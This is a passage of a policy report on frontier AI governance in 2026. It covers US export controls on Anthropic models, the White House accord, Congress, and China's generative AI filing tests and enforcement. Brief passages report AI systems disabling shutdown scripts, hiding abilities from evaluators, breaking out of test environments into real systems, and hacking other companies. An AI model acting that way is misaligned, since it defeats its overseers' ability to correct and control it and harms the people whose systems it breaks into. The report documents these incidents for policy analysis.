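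The letter's citations also did not quite match the restriction. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the restriction applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology, which is broader but does not settle whether access counts as an export. Before the letter was public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that export law offered at least a plausible framework. A software company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the restriction in court on 23 June.

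Commerce relaxed the restriction on 26 June, allowing listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them on both models, and Anthropic restored access from the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, describes the letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models.

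The Trump administration forced the withdrawal of a model from paying customers around the world without a new law, and so without the duties or procedures that a law on frontier AI might contain. By contrast, the order that Trump had revoked required companies to report. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had conducted no review and that none was necessary. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to the renamed safety institute when members asked who in the department had assessed the risk. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the administration making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process.

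The episode changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order. That is a real sanction, although a court may yet decide that the law doesn't support it. It targets access by customers and foreigners, so limiting the release of GPT-5.6 Sol did not prevent the model's involvement in the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI.

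### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The summer's break-ins increased the pressure on the White House. Amodei called for companies to slow development of new models, and Altman and Musk supported him, but Trump said "negative forces" were behind such concerns. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with six companies, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the July 2023 promises, did not sign.

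The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording of these commitments.

**Internal controls.** Each company will monitor the abilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely matches the summer's incidents. Unlike the 2023 promises on testing, these controls cover models that a company never intends to release.

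An internal team of company staff will check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and make sure any problems are fixed. The companies did not agree on how large the team must be or whether it can stop a training run.

**An independent external auditor or evaluator** will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is the accord's main advance on the 2023 promises, which covered outside testing of models but not audits of the companies' own procedures. The weakness is that each control is judged against the company's own design, so an auditor can correctly report that a weak control operates as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

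**A board committee** of independent directors will oversee the system, receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company deals with what they find, so bad news should reach people who can overrule the engineers. None of the four layers includes sending those reports to the government or the public, whereas one of the 2023 promises required public reports.

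The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could give the audits the common standard they lack, but the companies would be writing it themselves. It may also create legal problems, because competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

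The last clause accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. It sets no date, and the companies commit to the controls whether or not a law follows. The accord does not define a frontier model, set a deadline for the first audit or include a penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. Vice President JD Vance praised the accord the same day as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

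Signing the accord still carries some legal risk. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. All three could investigate a company that announced an independent audit and never arranged one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

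The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump defined its purpose as keeping America the world leader in AI. He did not ask it to inspect models or check whether the companies have kept to the accord, though its members' own agencies have considerable powers.

### Congress after the November elections

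Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had secured at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

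Congress needs more than a simple majority to make law over the president's objection. In the Senate, opponents can keep most bills from a final vote unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If Trump then vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
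|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | at least 259 | up to 31 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly support AI legislation. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have been among the leaders of the push for it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and argues for much stricter rules, thinks 60 votes are probably within reach. But he expects overriding a veto to be very hard at present levels of concern, unless supporters weaken a bill until it does little.

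The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would turn several ideas in the accord into law, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The administration has wanted federal law to override stricter state rules, so this change makes a veto more likely.

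In the Senate, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Biden's old threshold, to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, finds similar elements across the bipartisan bills, including audits, incident reports and ways to shut down a dangerous system. Congress has passed none of them, and any still unpassed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

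Members of Congress have some options that a veto can't easily block. Committees can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature, and Democrats have indicated they will ask how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, though some incoming committee chairs oppose one because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after an incident.

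The other option is to attach a measure to a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISSI properly this way. As of 1 December, the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to add to the 2027 defence bill concerned exports of advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported restricting those exports.

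## China's generative AI rules: what a provider must do before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been binding since 15 August 2023, whereas the US Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. They have no compute threshold, so they apply to any company that offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

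### The earlier rules on algorithms

The CAC adapted rules it had already written for two older technologies. In March 2022 it began to regulate recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what news and video apps show each user. Later that year it added rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media such as deepfakes. Both require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", roughly those that could sway many people or help them organise.

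At first, the algorithm filing only required a company to send the CAC its name, the type and use of its algorithm and a self-assessment within 10 working days of starting the service. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise infers from this timing that officials had intended a simple registration of services already in use.

DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* describes how Chinese companies rushed to offer similar products after ChatGPT's release. The CAC published a draft of the new Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May.

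### What the Measures require

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore give its staff an internal chatbot without following the Measures, and a laboratory can train a model, however powerful, as long as it keeps the model to itself. The older rules may still apply to the bank because they do not exempt internal use.

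Under Article 4, providers and users must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. The article also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination and to respect copyright, trade secrets, privacy and other people's health.

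Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as a producer of online content. Earlier Chinese rules distinguished between content producers and the platforms that carry their content, and a platform was usually liable only if it knew, or should have known, about a violation. A chatbot company cannot rely on that distinction, even though the user's question partly determines the answer. Some Chinese scholars think this burden is too heavy. The argument for it is that the company chose the training data and adjusted the model, so it had more influence over the answer than a video site has over its users' uploads.

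Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources. Companies may not infringe copyright or use personal information without consent or another legal ground, and they must take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires companies to give clear rules and training to the workers who label the data, and to spot-check their work.

Article 12 refers providers to the deep synthesis rules for labelling output. Those rules require an unobtrusive mark in generated media and a prominent label where the public might otherwise be misled.

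Once the service is running, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also act against people who use its service to break the law, and give people an easy way to complain, with published time limits for replies. Officials can inspect the company and require it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

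The most important duty before launch is in Article 17, which requires services with public opinion properties or a capacity for social mobilisation to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. According to Bit Wise, this in practice includes all typical public chatbots and image generators. Article 17 doesn't specify when either step must happen, and the 2022 rules give a company 10 days after launch to file, so someone reading only the legal text might reasonably think that a company could launch first.

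Under Article 20, if a foreign service available in China breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking access. OpenAI did not accept users from China, but people there bought ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao or got access through app stores. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to 解 and 赵 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed under the deep synthesis rules.

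### How the draft changed

The April draft was considerably stricter than the Interim Measures that followed. Ye reported that it would have made firms submit security assessments before launching their products (*China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, 2023). Sun and Zeng compared the two texts article by article (*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*), and the law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the main differences (*Full steam ahead*, 2023).

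| Matter | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | The provider must ensure it | The provider must take effective measures to increase it |
| Illegal output | The provider must prevent its recurrence within three months | The provider must stop it, correct the model and report, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
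| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt unless the public has access |
| Security assessment | Required before launch | Required for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to cooperate | No fines of its own, though other laws still allow them |

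The change to the accuracy requirement was probably the most important one for developers. Nobody knew how to build a language model that never produced falsehoods, so a company could not have met a duty to ensure accuracy, but it can show that it has filtered its data and tested its answers. Sun and Zeng similarly argue that a company that collects most of its training text from the internet can't guarantee that all of it is true.

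The draft already applied to services "provided to the public in mainland China", as the law blog Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023) noted. But it did not make clear whether a tool that a developer licensed to one company for its own staff counted as public. The exemption for internal use settled that question.

Sun and Zeng attribute much of the softening to objections from industry and legal experts. Those that gave feedback included Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other technology companies, as well as research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. They also note that the CAC alone wrote the draft, while the final text carries the names of ministries whose job is to promote growth and adds three articles in favour of innovation. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The CAC approved the final text internally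 on 23 May, only 13 days after the consultation closed, so it either accepted the objections very quickly or already expected to give way.

A few changes made the rules stricter for companies. They must now sign service agreements with registered users and supply technical and data support, as well as descriptions, during an inspection.

### The technical standard

The duty to take "effective measures" doesn't specify how much a provider must do. On 29 February 2024, TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical requirements for it in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document instructs companies to assess themselves against its requirements when they file, and to submit the report. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the numbers (State Administration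 for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so it is not legally binding. Based on the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the standard might become binding in practice, because companies need to show compliance to complete the filing. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the final version, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. These companies therefore helped to set the tests they must pass, as the American signatories will if they write common standards under the White House accord.

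Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. They also set minimum sizes for the list of keywords a company must build to detect unwanted content and the bank of questions it must build to test the model.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords for each risk | Questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
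| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | None | 20 |
| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries in total, and the question bank at least 2,000. Companies should update the keyword list weekly and the question bank monthly.

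The 31 risks do not include the abilities that most worried officials in Washington, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. The 2024 document did, in a general paragraph, tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and to the possible use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It did not require a test for any of these, and the national standard leaves the paragraph out.

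The national standard also drops a clause about models from other developers. Under the 2024 document, a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) had to choose one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use a foreign model if it retrained the model enough and showed that the result complied.

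### From finished model to public launch

Suppose Kapok, an invented company in Guangzhou, has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a public chatbot. It must make two filings.

Kapok's first filing is the algorithm filing from the 2022 rules, which it makes on a CAC website. According to the city's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, Kapok registers itself and then its algorithm. It uploads a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and a description for publication. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process told Bit Wise in 2024 that this filing was largely a formality.

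The second filing, which lawyers call the large model filing, is the difficult one. The Measures don't use that name. Kapok asks the provincial office of the CAC for the form and begins its own assessment.

**Checking the data.** Kapok must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category based on the first four groups of risks, Kapok must not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and exclude any source that now exceeds the limit. It also needs records of where the data came from: licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, and users' permission for anything they typed. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard gives no ratio. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that officials would find the rules on tracing data hard to enforce.

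Kapok then filters the whole collection and tests a sample of what remains. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of the data it checks must pass.

**Testing the answers.** Next, Kapok draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and has people judge the model's answers. It then repeats the test with software as the judge. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard applies this rate to the model's output before any filtering, so Kapok cannot pass by filtering the answers of a badly trained model.

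**Testing refusals.** Kapok builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, all about the first two groups of risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on topics including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, age and health. Kapok draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

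The pass rates translate into the following numbers for samples of the minimum size.

| Test | Sample | Pass rate | Most failures allowed | Number that fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 160 | 161 |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 | 101 |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 | 101 |
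| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answers | 16 |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals | 16 |

Suppose the human judges reject 84 of the 1,000 answers. Kapok passes that test with 16 to spare. But the model also answers 18 of the 300 questions it should refuse, three more than allowed, so it fails the refusal test with a rate of 94%. Kapok's engineers retrain the model to be more cautious. It now refuses 290 of those questions, but it also refuses 21 harmless ones, or 7%, and fails the test on questions it should answer. Refusing every question about politics or history wouldn't solve this, because the model has to answer some of them.

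The 90% pass rate applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can fail every question on some of them and still pass. If Kapok's bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on that subject. The model could give unacceptable answers to every question on four risks with that many questions, about 100 in all, and still meet the 90% rate. The refusal test would probably expose such a failure in the first two groups of risks, but no second test with a pass rate covers copyright or privacy.

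Kapok does all this testing itself. It is allowed to hire an outside assessor, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody had. The questions are also simple. Unlike the White House pledges, the 2024 draft did not require red-teaming, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question that a user had cleverly rephrased.

Under the 2024 document, at least three people sign the in-house assessment report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The report lists a result for every requirement. A failure, such as a sixteenth wrong answer, does not automatically end the application. On paper, it changes the result from "fully met" to "partially met", and the company can explain that another measure achieves the same effect or set out a plan for meeting the requirement later.

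Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. It advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, which would allow Kapok nine wrong answers instead of 15, and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000.

Kapok sends the provincial office its assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so that officials testing the chatbot can tell how much of its good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

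The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, Kapok revises the documents or the model and resubmits them, perhaps several times. Once satisfied, the office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology itself. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded papers, but the Guangzhou guide describes tests at both levels, at least for companies there. The CAC does not publish what it tests, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first.

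**Launch.** Once the national CAC approves, Kapok receives a filing number and can open the chatbot to the public. It must prominently display the model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), which counts 796 filed services by the end of February 2026. After launch, Kapok must monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and repeat its assessment after an important update. The standard does not define an important update, so a company that changes its model every few weeks may not know when to repeat the assessment.

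Kapok could have registered its chatbot locally, without a safety assessment report, if it had built the product on another company's filed model through an application programming interface (a connection that lets one program use another).

Scholars have disagreed about whether these requirements amount to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials ran the process more like a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits a company like Kapok better. Officials may never formally reject its model, since the company can always revise it and try again, but the chatbot stays offline until they accept the model. Zhang's description is closer to the experience of companies that build on a filed model.

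### The argument for this approach

Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Chinese regulators present these aims as compatible, so the Measures also promise to support domestic chips, shared computing resources and public training data. The jurist Wang Liming goes further. He has argued that the greatest danger for China is falling behind technologically, which makes slow development itself a security risk. On this view, it makes sense to leave laboratories alone and concentrate checks at public release.

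Speed is the other advantage. The CAC and its partners went from first draft to published rules in three months, while a law from the National People's Congress can take years. Because the rules are titled "interim", regulators can treat the first version as an experiment. They have since made adjustments, including the lighter registration for products built on filed models. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance", with a simpler filing process and lower costs for companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering limiting full tests to high-risk models.

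The same flexibility makes the rules hard to follow. The large model filing, the most demanding step, grew out of official practice rather than any article a company could read in advance. Officials might require something different of one applicant than they had of another three months earlier. A large company with a compliance department can cope with that more easily than a start-up. Still, the Measures let Chinese officials examine public chatbots before release at a time when American officials could do so only if the companies invited them.

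### Political control in a safety test

The main objection is that the procedure tests for political obedience and safety together and gives a single result. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and official documents use it for risks ranging from data leaks to subversion. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, notes in its introduction to the translated TC260 document that many of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar in other countries. But the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

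The first two groups contain 17 of the 31 risks but account for 850 (about 75%) of the minimum 1,130 test questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. Only these two groups have specific requirements for keywords and for questions the model should refuse. They include terrorism, pornography and racial discrimination, which many democracies also restrict, so not all of this is censorship. But a chatbot could lose marks in the same test for truthfully describing a forbidden protest or for encouraging violence.

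Chinese regulators see social stability as part of national security, and believe that a chatbot consulted by millions of people can threaten it. This position is consistent and explains why they regulated so early. It also means that a filing number is of little use to anyone abroad who wants to know whether a model is safe, because it does not show how much of the testing concerned politics.

A government that rejects the political tests could still adopt other parts of the procedure, such as access to the model without its filters and the power to delay a launch until the company has fixed a problem. Limiting that power to safety would be difficult. An authority that can withhold approval without publishing its tests or reasons can easily add political demands, and the company has little reason to complain in public because it needs the approval.

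## How China enforces its rules, and how far they reach frontier risk

By the end of April 2026, companies had completed the large model filing for 868 generative AI services and had registered another 530 applications that run on filed models. These totals combine Digital Policy Alert's figures for the end of February with the 72 filings and 49 registrations that its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives for March and April. Filings grew quickly in 2025, when companies completed 446 of the 748 on record at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

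The filing requirement has not stopped companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. But the totals include only successful applicants. They don't show how many companies gave up or are still waiting, or what officials made the successful ones change, so nobody can tell from them how strict the review is.

### Campaigns against misuse

Once services are running, the CAC relies heavily on campaigns, in which its offices around the country pursue one kind of violation for several months. By 2 September 2026, officials in a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that infringes the rights of minors. Officials in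 Beijing told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves. The app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo rechecked apps they already listed.

Two other drives in 2026 were broader than AI, so adding their figures to the first set would exaggerate how much enforcement concerns AI. Between January and May, the CAC took down more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts for fake, misleading or hard-to-verify content, Yicai Global (2026) reported. In August, regulators announced penalties for more than 400 apps and software kits that had mishandled personal data, and ordered app stores to remove some of them, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026).

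The campaign against AI misuse mostly affected people who post AI-generated material and the platforms that carry it. The number of items removed indicates how hard officials worked but not whether they succeeded, because the CAC did not estimate how much banned content stayed online or how many removals were mistakes. None of the campaign's four targets concerns hacking or weapons.

### Three cases

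In the best-known case, the CAC announced on 28 April 2026 that three products from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were not labelling AI-generated content effectively. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, identifies them as Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, a site for generating content. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the newer measures on labelling. According to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. The CAC gave no details of the penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone paid a fine.

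The CAC published two smaller cases on 15 September without naming the companies. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes both. In one, a company in Sichuan ran a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that answered questions and generated images. The company had not labelled its output or completed a security assessment. Officials ordered it to take the program offline, citing the deep synthesis rules, the labelling measures and the rules on security assessments.

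The other company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models and returned the answers. It had not trained a model itself, but officials decided that it was still offering a generative AI service and should have completed a security assessment. Under the Interim Measures and the assessment rules, they ordered corrections, warned the company and disciplined the staff responsible. HexCode advises similar businesses not to assume that the model's developer carries all the legal duties, though the case does not mean that every product built on someone else's model needs a full assessment.

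In these cases a single failure led to a warning and two failures led to removal, but three cases are too few to confirm a pattern. Other laws allow much heavier penalties. According to the law firm White & Case, a company that breaks the personal information law can be fined up to 50 million yuan and may have to stop doing business. The CAC's announcements rarely give enough detail to show how close penalties for AI companies come to these limits.

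### Labels, a revised law and artificial companions

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They build on the labelling duty in the deep synthesis rules, which remain in force, and require two kinds of label. Users can see or hear the first kind, such as a line of text on a video, and it must also be on any copy they download. The second kind is in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, and identifies the provider and the item.

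The rules also require platforms that distribute content to check files for the hidden label, tell viewers when they find one, and give users a way to declare AI-generated posts. If a platform finds only signs of AI generation, it marks the item as suspected AI content. These measures should help people recognise fakes made with mainstream products, but they will do less against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and never adds a label.

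The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It added provisions on AI and tied the law more closely to those on data security and personal information, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. The new AI article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks. It gives officials a basis for later rules in national law, which ranks above the CAC's own measures, but it does not specify what developers must test or when they must stop. The revision also raised the maximum fine for the gravest cyber security failures to 10 million yuan, a more immediate concern for companies.

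The third addition covers services that imitate people, such as artificial friends and partners. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported in late 2025 that the CAC was planning measures for them. The draft of that December would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* reported that the two companies had decided to disable these agents as the date approached. Two of the country's largest AI companies thus gave up a feature before the regulator had penalised anyone under the new rules. Such changes are not included in penalty counts, and they may be a larger effect of the rules than the penalties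 themselves.

### Loss of control and weapons in Chinese rules

None of China's rules on AI services requires a developer to test whether a model can break into computers, escape its operators' control or help someone make a weapon. Suppose Kapok, the invented company from Guangzhou, trains a model to hack and tests it on its own network, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The Interim Measures exempt that work because the public has no access to the model. If Kapok's agents then broke into another company's computers, Chinese laws against hacking would apply only after the damage had occurred.

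China's rules on research ethics come closer to addressing frontier risk. Since December 2023, companies and universities have needed an expert review before developing highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. This review covers the research stage, which the Interim Measures leave out. But the ethics committee and outside experts review a project's plans, so they can't tell what the finished model can do.

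The rules also leave a gap for open-weight models, and it is a large one because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The Interim Measures regulate services to the public in mainland China and impose no separate duty on publishing weights. A developer can therefore meet the CAC's requirements for its chatbot in China while people abroad download the same model, remove its safeguards and use it for any purpose. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Standard.

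Chinese officials have written about these dangers at length, mostly in guidance. TC260, the standards committee behind the tests for chatbots, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's direction. The framework could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also described how models could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

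TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. It no longer treats loss of control as only a distant scenario. A boxed passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches OpenAI's July incident, though the passage doesn't name the company. The framework also lists autonomous cyber attacks as a separate risk, and its preface raises the concern that self-improving AI systems could develop faster than people can predict or control.

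An appendix on agents is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves any high-risk action. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any remaining processes. Limits on permissions could plausibly have helped in the summer's break-ins if the developers had applied them to internal tests.

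A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still measure companies against it, according to CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also expected companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. But the testing needed to measure companies this way is not yet in place. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the CAC's technical centres, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the country still lacked regular professional testing of models' guardrails, as well as testing for contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components.

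Two further measures deal with agents directly. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. Such a policy directs officials and shapes later rules, but normally a company can't be fined under it alone. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

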